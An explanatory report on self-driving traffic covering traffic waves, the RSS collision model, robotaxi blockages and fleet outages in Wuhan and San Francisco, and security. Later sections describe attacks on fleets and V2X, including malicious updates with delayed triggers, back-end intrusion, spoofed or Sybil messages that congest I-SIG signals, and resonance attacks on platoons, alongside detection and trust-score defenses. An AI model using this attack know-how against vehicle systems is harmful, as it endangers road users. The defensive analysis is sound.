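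Longer gaps also help, even without radio. Human drivers can create traffic jams without an outside cause, as a Japanese experiment showed in 2008 with 22 cars on a circular track. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) repeated this setup with 21 cars, one of which a computer could drive. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a steady wave of braking and accelerating had formed after about 90 seconds of human driving. The wave faded when the computer took over that car and kept a long gap, and it came back when a human resumed driving.

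Researchers have since tried this with 100 controlled cars on a motorway, Interstate 24 near Nashville. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, found that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes made the speed of the traffic around it vary less. Other cars in the experiment used programs that had learned by trial and error in simulation, which Jang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. Korbmacher and colleagues report that these programs also improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. Automated cars can therefore make traffic smoother or rougher, depending on their design.

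A newer experiment suggests that human drivers may be better at preventing traffic waves than their reputation implies. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, recorded 25 human drivers following one another at around 39 km/h in Hefei, China. Small disturbances faded and no wave formed. When the researchers simulated the same line of cars with commercial cruise control, six bands of slow traffic appeared. Across their simulations, such waves raised fuel consumption by a factor of 2.7 to 5.0. The researchers suggest that human drivers damp disturbances because they don't keep a fixed time gap. Above a certain speed, they often leave much more room, which lets them absorb a slowdown without braking hard.

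This is hard to reconcile with the jam on the Japanese track, though that track was circular, so a disturbance kept coming round instead of leaving the line after the last car, as it would on a straight road. The comparison between human drivers and cruise control is also uneven, because Zhou and colleagues observed the drivers but simulated the cruise control. The rigid uniformity of the machines, which they blame, can't be the whole explanation, because a line of identical cars is stable in Korbmacher and colleagues' model as long as the time gap is long enough.

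None of these experiments tested robotaxis, whose software may follow other cars quite differently. A company could test this by driving 20 of its own cars in a line, but a line on the street would also include its rivals' cars.

### A formal rule against collisions

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a shared rule for preventing crashes, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for how much room a car must leave and what it must do if it has less.

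For two cars driving in the same direction, RSS calculates the distance at which the rear car can still stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes. Suppose the rear car's speed is *v*₁ and the front car's is *v*₂. The rear car has a response time *ρ*, during which it may still be accelerating at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The minimum safe distance is

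*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

Suppose both cars drive at 50 km/h, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of at most 2 m/s², and braking rates of *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 23 metres. If the rear car had to assume that the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming the worst about everyone would prevent normal traffic flow.

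Two cars can't collide without first getting closer than the safe distance. At that moment, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and brake. If it does, it either returns to a safe distance or stops in time. The same reasoning applies every time the cars get too close, so they never collide as long as the rear car brakes each time. Each car can also deal with its neighbours one at a time, because each neighbour sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration and the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to sideways movement and prove that there are no collisions on a multi-lane road if every car follows them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to verify the part of RSS that deals with cars in line.

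If its assumptions hold, RSS is an exception to the pattern so far, because safe behaviour by each car is enough to prevent collisions on the whole street. But the assumptions are demanding, since the cars must measure distance and speed correctly and the road surface must allow the braking that the formula assumes.

The companies also have to use compatible numbers. Suppose one company assumes that no car ahead will brake harder than 6 m/s². With the other numbers unchanged, its cars keep a distance of about 19 metres at 50 km/h. If a rival's car brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind it needs 23 metres. It is four metres short, and in the worst case it hits the rival's car. Each company could have proved its cars safe under its own assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that regulators set these values, which would remove the mismatch.

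Even then, the proof doesn't show that traffic moves, because cars that stand still forever never collide. All four cars in the deadlocked junction could be obeying RSS, since each is right not to drive into an occupied square. RSS also relies on traffic rules to determine which route has priority. If two cars get dangerously close where neither has priority and neither is clearly ahead, RSS requires both to brake. It doesn't rule out waves of braking that grow down a line of cars, as long as each car keeps enough distance.

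In computer science, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to allow agile driving because they expected overcautious cars to confuse human drivers and block traffic. But they didn't prove the liveness property that every car eventually gets through.

*Rules of the Road* (2020) proves both properties for cars that follow a common protocol, but the proof of progress holds only in sparse traffic. The car that has waited longest gets priority, so no car waits forever while others keep passing it. There must also be too few cars to fill the smallest loop of road, just as three cars can't fill the four squares of the junction. Traffic after a concert could easily exceed that number, so the street may need a limit on how many cars can enter.

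### Robotaxis that blocked the road

Small blockages involving several robotaxis do happen, though most public accounts rely on bystanders' videos. In 2025, three Waymos in San Francisco got into a standoff even though they shared an owner and a back-end. This looks like miscoordination, because all three presumably had the same goal of clearing the road.

A longer queue formed in San Francisco in 2026. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a Tesla driver's video of 23 Waymos behind a van on Brannan Street. The van had apparently parked in the second lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. If so, this wasn't a deadlock, because the van wasn't waiting for the Waymos and the queue could clear as soon as it drove off. The failure came from many cars following the same reasonable rule. One car that won't cross a solid line is a minor nuisance,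 but 23, at about seven metres each, fill about 160 metres of road. Human drivers vary more, and some would probably have crossed the line when it was safe.

The video also shows a single Waymo at a faulty railway barrier that keeps opening and closing. Other drivers carefully go around it, while the Waymo waits and eventually turns into a parking space. One car's caution can cause trouble without any interaction between self-driving cars, and a fleet of identical cars multiplies that trouble. It is unclear whether Waymo's back-end kept sending cars to Brannan Street after the first ones got stuck. If it did, better dispatching could have kept the queue short without changing how the cars drive.

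Another case involved just two cars. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports on a May 2026 video by a woman who sat behind two motionless Waymos through ten green lights before calling the emergency services. According to the headline, she waited 50 minutes. That would mean five minutes per light cycle, which is long, so one of the numbers may be imprecise or the ten cycles may cover only part of the wait.

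A video taken from behind can't show why the cars stopped. One may have broken down and blocked the other, which would call for a tow truck. Both may have stopped for the same reason, which would call for a software fix. Or each may have been waiting for the other to move, in which case the cars would need a way to break ties. Waymo's records of what each car detected and planned could probably show which happened.

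## What can stop or take over a whole fleet at once?

The 23 Waymos on Brannan Street queued behind one van. But if something that every car in a fleet depends on fails, cars all over a city can stop in the same minute, even when nothing blocks the road. This is called a common-cause failure, and it can't be predicted from how often single cars break down.

Suppose each of 100 cars has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down in any given hour. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all 100 happen in the same hour is 0.001¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰, which in practice means never. Now suppose all the cars also depend on one server, which fails in one hour out of 10,000 (about once every 14 months), and they stop when it fails. The chance that all 100 stop in the same hour is now one in 10,000, yet each car's own chance of stopping rises only from 0.1% to 0.11% per hour. A company that only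 counted breakdowns per car would hardly notice the server's effect.

### What a fleet shares

| Shared part | How one fault can reach many cars | Who depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Every car misreads the same scene in the same way. | One company's fleet |
| Maps | A false closure turns every car away from an open street. | One company's fleet, or several if they use the same supplier |
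| Back-end | Cars lose their instructions, or all receive the same bad one. | One company's fleet |
| Mobile network | Cars lose contact with the back-end and with remote assistance. | All companies, and the emergency services' own phones |
| Remote assistance | Too many cars ask for help at once and have to wait. | One company's fleet |
| Charging | Cars run flat, or return to a depot that has no power. | One company's fleet, though every depot needs the electricity grid |

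Software faults have already affected whole fleets. Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after several cases of its cars driving past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Later that year, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. All the cars in a fleet also share its legal permission to drive, so a regulator can withdraw it from all of them in a day.

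### The stoppage in Wuhan

Baidu runs more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, China, under the name Apollo Go, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). On 31 March 2026, many of them stopped in the road. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

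Reports differ on how many robotaxis stopped. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) takes its figure of at least 100 from a traffic officer in a video. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, attributes "more than 100" to the police statement. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives 80 to 100. All these figures are around a tenth of the city's fleet, so most of the cars were either off the road that evening or unaffected by the fault.

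One passenger was on an elevated section of a ring road when his robotaxi stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that a trip that should have taken 20 minutes took him nearly two hours, and that nobody answered his calls to customer service. He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The police reported no injuries. Wang mentions online videos of stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind, and 凤凰网科技 reports several rear-end collisions.

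The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", and they did not elaborate. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested a breakdown in communication with the back-end more than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技 states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost their connection to the cloud and then stopped automatically as a precaution. An automated message in the ring-road passenger's car gave a "network issue" as the cause, which is consistent with a lost connection but may have been a stock phrase.

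Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. By 5 September, Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The most likely explanation so far is a lost link to the back-end, but neither the police nor Baidu has confirmed it.

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the day after the stoppage. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported in late April that China had since stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and kept companies from adding cars to their fleets. One company's failure therefore also held back its rivals. Authorisations were back in force by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). In early August, people in some outer districts of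 Wuhan could order Baidu's cars again, though FintecDaily found that customers in one district waited a long time without getting one. The recovery was still incomplete in late November, when local officials described road tests in one zone as preparation for a staged return of commercial service, according to the business site 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The company also acknowledged that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which delayed the answers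 and added to the congestion.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked Waymo for details. Waymo (2026) replied that traffic lights began to fail around noon but caused its cars little trouble. At about 3 p.m. it started to bring some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55.

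829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Their records include 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of these cases, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo objects that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some cars may not have needed the help they received.

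*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its records are incomplete, because staff had more urgent work than documenting robotaxis, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

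The city received most of the reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A company can stop accepting passengers immediately, but its cars still have to park or drive back to a depot through the same dark junctions and traffic jam.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, but Waymo's own accounts blame the backlog of requests instead of lost connections. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said that the surge in requests that stopped the cars had also delayed answers on its hotline for firefighters and police trying to get them moved.

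### How a queue for help stops a fleet

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car needs help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes to answer. That is 2,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 33 people busy at any moment. If 40 people are on duty and the requests arrive at random, the average wait is a few seconds.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car asks for help 12 times an hour. The work rises to 24,000 minutes an hour, enough to keep 400 people busy. With only 40 people, the queue grows until most of the fleet is in it, then stops growing because waiting cars make no further requests.

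Forty people who take two minutes per answer release 20 cars a minute. Each car then drives for five minutes before it needs help again, so 20 × 5 = 100 cars are driving at any one time. The other 900 are standing still, 40 of them receiving help and 860 waiting for it. A car waits 860 / 20 = 43 minutes, drives for five, and joins the queue again. The backlog would build quickly, with nearly 600 cars standing still five minutes after the lights failed.

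Waymo's fleet did far better than this, with about two long stops per car over the whole period. But the calculation may help explain why the trouble started so suddenly around 5 p.m., even though the lights had been out since noon. Waiting times stay short while the staff can keep up, but rise steeply once questions come in faster than the staff can answer them.

Keeping 400 people on duty in case of a power cut would be expensive, so it makes more sense to reduce the number of requests from the cars. Waymo now marks a blacked-out region for all its cars at once, so they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It has also added an alarm for sudden surges in requests. Marking the region once replaces thousands of separate answers, but a mistaken marking would mislead every car there.

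### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

Cars with separate batteries can still run out of power together if the same traffic jam drains them and keeps them from their chargers. This happened on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reported no injuries. The stalled cars then blocked traffic, which Popa (2026) also reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

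Waymo's share of the blame for the jam is disputed. In a letter to the city, Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, blamed Waymo's cars for several key obstructions. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) points to other causes, including larger crowds than expected and the many people who came in their own cars. San Francisco's mayor nevertheless asked the state what could be done about Waymo's part in the jam (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026).

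### Why one stop is safe and hundreds are not

A single car that is confused or has lost its connection usually makes everyone safer by stopping, because other traffic can go around it. This reasoning fails when many cars stop at once. Suppose a district has 2,000 blocks of narrow street, a stopped car closes the block it is in, and an ambulance has to drive through 20 blocks. A car that stops in a random block has a 1% chance of being on the ambulance's route. If 100 cars stop this way, the chance that at least one is on the route is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

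Clearing the road also takes longer. If five crews each need half an hour per car, 100 cars take them ten hours, and the crews have to get through the traffic first. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out in a commentary that somebody may have to free particular cars before others can move. This is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

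Where a car stops also matters. The collisions in Wuhan suggest that stopping in a lane of a fast road is unsafe even for a single car. Zhu argues that cars in this situation should be able to pull over.

### Attacks on the same parts

None of these accounts mentions an attacker. But an attacker who could make the same parts fail might cause similar disruption, and could choose when it happens.

| Attack | What it assumes | What it changes | What it can achieve |
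|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end intrusion | Access to the servers that direct the fleet | Destinations, map closures or answers to cars' questions | Cars across a city stop, gather or stay away |
| Malicious update | The ability to issue software that cars accept as genuine | How the cars drive | Control of every car that installs it |
| Mass summoning | Many customer accounts | Demand for cars in one street | A blocked street, without any break-in |
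| Self-spreading infection | Control of one robot, and a flaw that other robots share | The software of one nearby robot after another | Control of many robots without access to the back-end |

The damage from a compromised back-end depends on which instructions the cars obey. If remote assistance can only answer a car's questions, the car's own software still checks for crossing traffic after receiving a false "yes, you may go." If the back-end can order every car to stop immediately, an intruder could reproduce the Wuhan stoppage with one command.

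A malicious update is worse because it can replace the software that makes those checks. Cars can require a valid digital signature on every update, but if an attacker inserts code before the company signs the update, the signature will still be valid. The code could also stay inactive until a set date, so that every car malfunctions at once.

People can crowd a street with robotaxis by ordering many at once, without breaking into any system. In 2025, pranksters in San Francisco ordered a crowd of Waymos to one street at the same time. At about seven metres per car, a 200-metre lane holds 28 cars, so about 30 customers acting together could fill it. A company can limit how many cars it sends to one street, but the limit would also leave genuine customers waiting when many order at once, such as at the end of a concert.

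An attacker could also overload remote assistance without accessing the company's computers. In the earlier example, 40 staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour and normally receive 1,000, so 200 extra requests an hour would use up all their spare time. An attacker could cause that many by tampering with the signs at a junction that 200 of the company's cars cross every hour, if each car asks what to do. Cars on the other side of the city would then begin to wait longer for help too.

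In 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in robots made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of four-legged and humanoid machines. A compromised robot could take over other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range, so an attack could spread without a central server. Nobody has shown this in robotaxis, but they constantly pass one another, and a similar flaw in a V2X radio could let an attack spread from car to car at junctions. If one car were infected and the number doubled every ten minutes, there would be 64 infected cars after an hour and more than 1,000 after an hour and 40 minutes. Shutting down the back-end wouldn't stop the spread, and might prevent the company from sending a repair.

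### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct protection against a lost connection is local fallback, the car's ability to bring itself to safety using only its own equipment. China completed the draft of a mandatory national standard on this in June 2026. According to the commentary *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), the draft permits remote assistance but does not let the car depend on it for driving. If communication becomes unstable or assistance fails, the car must handle the situation itself, for example by making a safe stop. The draft also requires companies to document how their cars handle faults and show that this works outside ideal test conditions.

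The rule would help most if it also specified where cars may stop. If 凤凰网科技 is right about Wuhan, the cars there followed a local rule to stop where they were when they lost the connection. A better fallback would let each car finish its trip or drive to a parking space. This requires more capable onboard software and creates a security risk, because a car that keeps driving without a connection can't receive notice of a newly closed road, and its company can't call it back if an intruder has taken control of it. But if a car stops whenever it loses the connection, an outsider can stop it with a radio jammer and no credentials.

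Staged updates limit how many cars a bad update can reach. Suppose a company with 4,000 cars installs an update on 40 of them and waits a day. If those 40 cars drive around the clock, they log 960 hours in total. A fault that appears once per 1,000 hours has about a 62% chance of appearing in that time, while only 1% of the fleet is exposed. But a day's trial would almost certainly miss a fault that only appears in a power cut, or malicious code set to activate on a later date. Staging also delays urgent repairs. If the update closes a security hole, the other 3,960 cars stay vulnerable for another day, and attackers may be able to find the hole by studying the repaired cars.

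A company could also divide its fleet evenly between two different driving programs. Suppose each has a one in 10,000 chance of a disabling fault in a given hour, and the faults are independent. The chance that the whole fleet stops falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, but the chance that at least half of it stops doubles to about one in 5,000. The company also has to pay to develop and test two programs. Splitting the fleet helps less if both teams overlook the same rare situation, and it doesn't help at all if the mobile network fails or the whole city loses power. The two programs would also need compatible conventions, or the company's own cars could get into standoffs with each other.

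San Francisco already sends self-driving car companies messages asking them to keep their cars away from emergencies. During the power cut, it sent two such messages about a fire, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. A Waymo still blocked a fire crew, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold with the company. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, with joint exercises to test them. These plans and exercises should cost much less than a second driving program, though an exercise with a few cars may not show how the company's staff would cope with a surge of requests from hundreds of cars.

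Emergency commands sent directly to the cars would avoid the telephone queue, but they would also add a component shared by all three companies on the street. Anyone who could forge a command to stop immediately could block the whole city, including its fire engines. A command to keep out of one block for the next hour would be much less useful to an attacker, because it could only close that block until it expired. It would also be less useful to firefighters if a robotaxi were already in the way, since they would need a command that makes the car pull aside. Restricting that command to cars within a short distance of the fire engine would limit the harm from a stolen key.

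## What can one car achieve by sending false messages?

Unlike an attacker who controls a back-end, an insider with one compromised car can reach only the vehicles and roadside units within radio range, typically a few hundred metres. How much harm its false messages can do depends on how the receivers check them.

### From sender to receiver

In the United States, each car equipped with V2X broadcasts a Basic Safety Message ten times a second, giving its position, speed, heading and brake status. European cars send a similar message, plus a separate alert for emergencies.

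Before broadcasting, the car's radio unit signs the message with a private key, a secret number that only this unit should hold. It attaches a certificate containing the matching public key and the issuing authority's signature. The IEEE 1609.2 standard defines how this works, and the Security Credential Management System (SCMS) issues the certificates in North America. Each vehicle receives a set of short-lived pseudonym certificates, which show that it is enrolled without revealing which vehicle it is. The vehicle switches between them so that listeners can't easily track it.

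The receiving car checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate, that the certificate is still valid, that the signature fits the message, and that the timestamp is recent. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026), a sender without credentials can't produce a valid signature, and changing even one digit of somebody else's message invalidates its signature. The timestamp also exposes most replay attacks, in which an outsider records a genuine message and broadcasts it later.

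None of these checks compares a message with the actual road, so an insider's false message passes them all. The attacker can do this without breaking into the radio unit, because the unit would sign a false position if it received false readings from elsewhere in the car.

### Five kinds of false message

| Attack | What it assumes | What it changes | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| False position or speed | One compromised car | Where the car appears to be, or how fast it appears to move | Others brake or give way to a car that isn't there |
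| Delayed messages | One compromised car | The age of true measurements | Others misjudge the gap |
| Invented hazard | One compromised car, and few honest witnesses | An obstacle appears in an empty passage | Cars stop or take a detour |
| Hidden hazard | One compromised car, and few honest witnesses | A real obstacle seems to have gone | Cars drive into a queue or a blocked lane |
| Sybil attack | Several valid certificates that work at the same time | One car appears to be many | A false traffic jam, or a false majority |

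An insider can hold back its measurements for two seconds and then sign them with a current timestamp. At 50 km/h, the reported position is then 28 metres behind the car. These delayed messages are hard to detect because they describe a journey the car really made.

A Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many separate participants, makes the other lies more convincing. On the street with the narrow passage, one car could report an obstacle there and then confirm it under nine other names. The attacker needs credentials for all of them, which it might copy from other cars or take from a car that holds several pseudonyms at once. Medam notes that certificates alone don't stop this, and that receivers also need to examine the radio signal. The signal can expose the attack because ten cars spread along a street shouldn't all transmit from the same spot.

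False messages can do real harm to a system that acts directly on the messages it receives, but they can do little to today's robotaxis, which rely mainly on their own sensors.

### One parked car against a traffic signal

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied one such system, I-SIG, in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*. I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation sponsored, uses cars' safety messages to help control traffic lights. It estimates when each car will reach the stop line and chooses the green times that minimise total delay. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it had reduced total delay by 26.6%.

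The researchers assumed a single attacker with valid credentials, an ordinary laptop and knowledge of how the junction worked. The attacker's car could be parked at a nearby petrol station, since it only had to report a false position on the road. They simulated traffic at a typical junction, took 873 snapshots of it, and tried every false arrival time and direction in each one. In 99.9% of the snapshots, at least one false message increased the total delay, by as much as 68.1%. I-SIG had cut the delay by 26.6%, so a 68.1% increase would make it 23.4% longer than without the system.

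Surprisingly, one car can do this even though the system is balancing the interests of over a hundred. The most harmful message always announced a car that would arrive very late. I-SIG had to finish each plan within a few seconds on a modest roadside computer, so it looked only two stages ahead. Each direction got one green light in those two stages, and the system kept it green until the last expected car had passed, while everyone on the crossing road waited. Looking further ahead weakened the attack, because the system could then make a late car wait for the next green light.

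Another version of the attack works during the years when many cars still have no radio. When fewer than 95% of cars have one, I-SIG estimates where the unequipped cars are. If an equipped car reports that it has stopped in a lane, the software counts a queue filling the lane ahead of it, with one car every 6.56 metres. An attacker who claims to be stopped in an empty lane, 200 metres from the stop line, therefore adds about 30 imaginary cars.

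Chen and colleagues then simulated an hour of continuous attacks on a real junction, using traffic volumes they had counted from video. Queues for the left turn grew until they blocked the neighbouring lanes. During the jam, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

Nobody has tried this attack on a public road, and the signal hardware still limits how long any light can stay green. The United States has been moving from Wi-Fi-based radio to C-V2X since 2018, but this doesn't remove the weakness, which lies in how the system uses the positions it receives. The street in our example has no traffic lights, but a controller that reserved space in its junction for approaching cars would depend on the same kind of message.

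Chen and colleagues recommended more robust algorithms, faster roadside computers, and checks against sensors that the city controls. Shen, Wan and colleagues later developed the last idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, which combines roadside sensors with patterns that genuine traffic has to follow. A sensor that detects an empty lane can expose the 30 imaginary cars, even if the message that created them has a valid signature.

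### One member against a platoon

In a platoon, a line of cars that automatically keep a short distance from one another, an attacker who controls one of the cars can cause a crash without sending false messages. *Vehicular Platooning in an Adversarial Environment* (Dadras, Gerdes and Sharma, 2015) analyses such an attack. Each car's controller multiplies the errors in spacing and speed by fixed numbers, called gains, to set how strongly the car accelerates or brakes. The attacker changes the gains in their own car and repeatedly speeds up and slows down at a resonant frequency, at which the other cars' responses amplify the movement, much as small, well-timed pushes drive a swing higher.

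The study proves that this attack can succeed from any position in the platoon, at frequencies the other cars can physically follow. It also shows that string stability alone doesn't guarantee safe operation. *Security of Vehicular Platooning* (Dadras, 2019) describes a design in which each car responds to both the car in front and the car behind, so even the last car can disturb those ahead. In one simulation, an attacker in last place caused the platoon to crash into its leader after about 27 seconds.

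The earlier worked example of an unstable line of cars shows why deliberate movements are worse than accidental ones. According to the formula in that example, the line amplifies a change of speed most strongly when the change repeats about every 13.5 seconds. Ordinary traffic would keep to that rhythm only by chance, but an attacker can keep to it indefinitely.

False messages create another danger when cars rely on radio to follow each other closely. Suppose a platoon drives at 72 km/h with gaps of ten metres, which are safe only because each car immediately broadcasts that it is braking. One car brakes hard while broadcasting that its speed is steady. If the car behind needs half a second to detect the braking with its own sensors, it travels ten metres, the length of the gap, in that time.

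Later work looked for ways to limit the damage. Dadras developed a controller that keeps the platoon together during an attack, and methods to identify the attacker from the cars' movements. Al-Hashimi, Oza and colleagues tested another countermeasure on a hardware testbed and report that it lets the platoon slow down gradually without collisions. These studies used simple models and small experiments. Their results matter more for lorries on motorways than for robotaxis in city traffic, which don't drive in platoons.

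### How a car can detect a lie

Misbehaviour detection means checking whether the content of a correctly signed message is plausible. The simplest checks need only the messages and some physics. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second between messages. If it appears to have moved 20 metres, it would have to be driving at 720 km/h, so a receiver can reject the message. A receiver can also reject a position beyond radio range. But an attacker whose imaginary car moves smoothly along the road will pass these checks.

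The receiving car can also compare the message with what its own sensors detect. If a message places a car 30 metres ahead in an open lane, and neither the radar nor the cameras find anything there, the message is probably false. This check doesn't work when the reported car would be hidden from the sensors, for example behind a parked van, which is where V2X is most useful. An attacker may be able to deceive the sensors as well.

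Learned detectors look for subtler signs, such as a combination of speed and position that rarely occurs in honest traffic. Researchers often test them on VeReMi, a public collection of labelled messages from simulated vehicles. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) used it to compare two detectors. One learned by trial and error and considers the order of recent messages, while the other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. The researchers also deleted some of the data to imitate lost messages and faulty sensors.

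The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of false messages it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| False message | Trial-and-error detector, complete data | Same detector, 20% missing at random | XGBoost, complete data | XGBoost, 20% missing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position every time | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
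| Position shifted by a fixed amount | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Delayed messages were the hardest to detect when the data were complete. In that test, the trial-and-error detector was right 91% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.82. These figures mean that it flagged at most about 11% of honest messages (if all its errors were false alarms) and missed at most about 30% of delayed ones (if all were misses). For a car that always reports the same position, the limits are roughly 1% and 4%.

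Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per message is too high for a system to act on every alarm. An honest car sends ten messages a second, so it would trigger a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A practical system has to wait for several alarms about the same car, which gives a real attacker more time.

Sedar and Kalalas also tested an attacker who hides false speeds by putting plausible numbers where data are missing. This worked in 58% to 78% of attempts against the trial-and-error detector, whose overall accuracy stayed around 90%, and in at most 35% against XGBoost. The trial-and-error detector had the better scores in most of the table but was much easier to evade, so a high score against ordinary attacks is weak evidence of security.

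Tests on simulated attacks have several limits. Most of the attackers in VeReMi follow a fixed script, such as broadcasting a random speed, whereas a real attacker could practise against a copy of the detector. False alarms may also be more common on real streets, where tall buildings distort the satellite positions of honest cars. And a recorded dataset can't show whether an undetected false message would have caused a crash or only a brief delay.

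When a detector is unsure about a message, the car still has to decide whether to act on it. Ignoring a genuine emergency warning can be as dangerous as believing a false one. Medam proposes that the car classify each message within 10 milliseconds and pass doubtful ones to a roadside unit, which would take up to another 50 milliseconds to compare them with observations from other vehicles. That would leave time before the next message arrives, but the proposal includes no simulation or road test.

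### Reports, revocation and trust scores

A car that ignores a false message protects only itself. To protect others, it can report the sender to a central authority, which can revoke the sender's credentials and tell all cars to reject the sender's messages. The authority then has to decide which reports to believe, since an attacker can also file false reports about honest cars.

One way to decide whether to believe a car is to give it a trust score, which rises when its reports prove correct and falls when they prove false. An insider can exploit this by reporting potholes and light traffic honestly for weeks to build up a good score, then lying about an accident.

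*IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) counters this by making a car lose more trust when it lies about a serious event. Let *L* be one car's trust in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the first car reaches an event and sees that the other's report was correct, it raises the score to *L* + *a*(1 − *L*). If the report was false, it lowers the score to (1 − *b*)*L*. For a trivial event, *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.054. For a severe event in a critical place that both cars could observe well, *a* is 0.135 and *b* is 0.668. A car with a score of 0.8 that lies once about such a severe event drops to about 0.27, and it needs 43 correct reports about trivial events to return to 0.8.

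The central authority combines the ratings from many cars. It gives less weight to cars whose ratings regularly differ from the majority's, which makes it harder for attackers to improve each other's reputations and damage those of honest cars.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested IPEK in a simulation with 150 vehicles, in which around a quarter were attackers who hid severe hazards.

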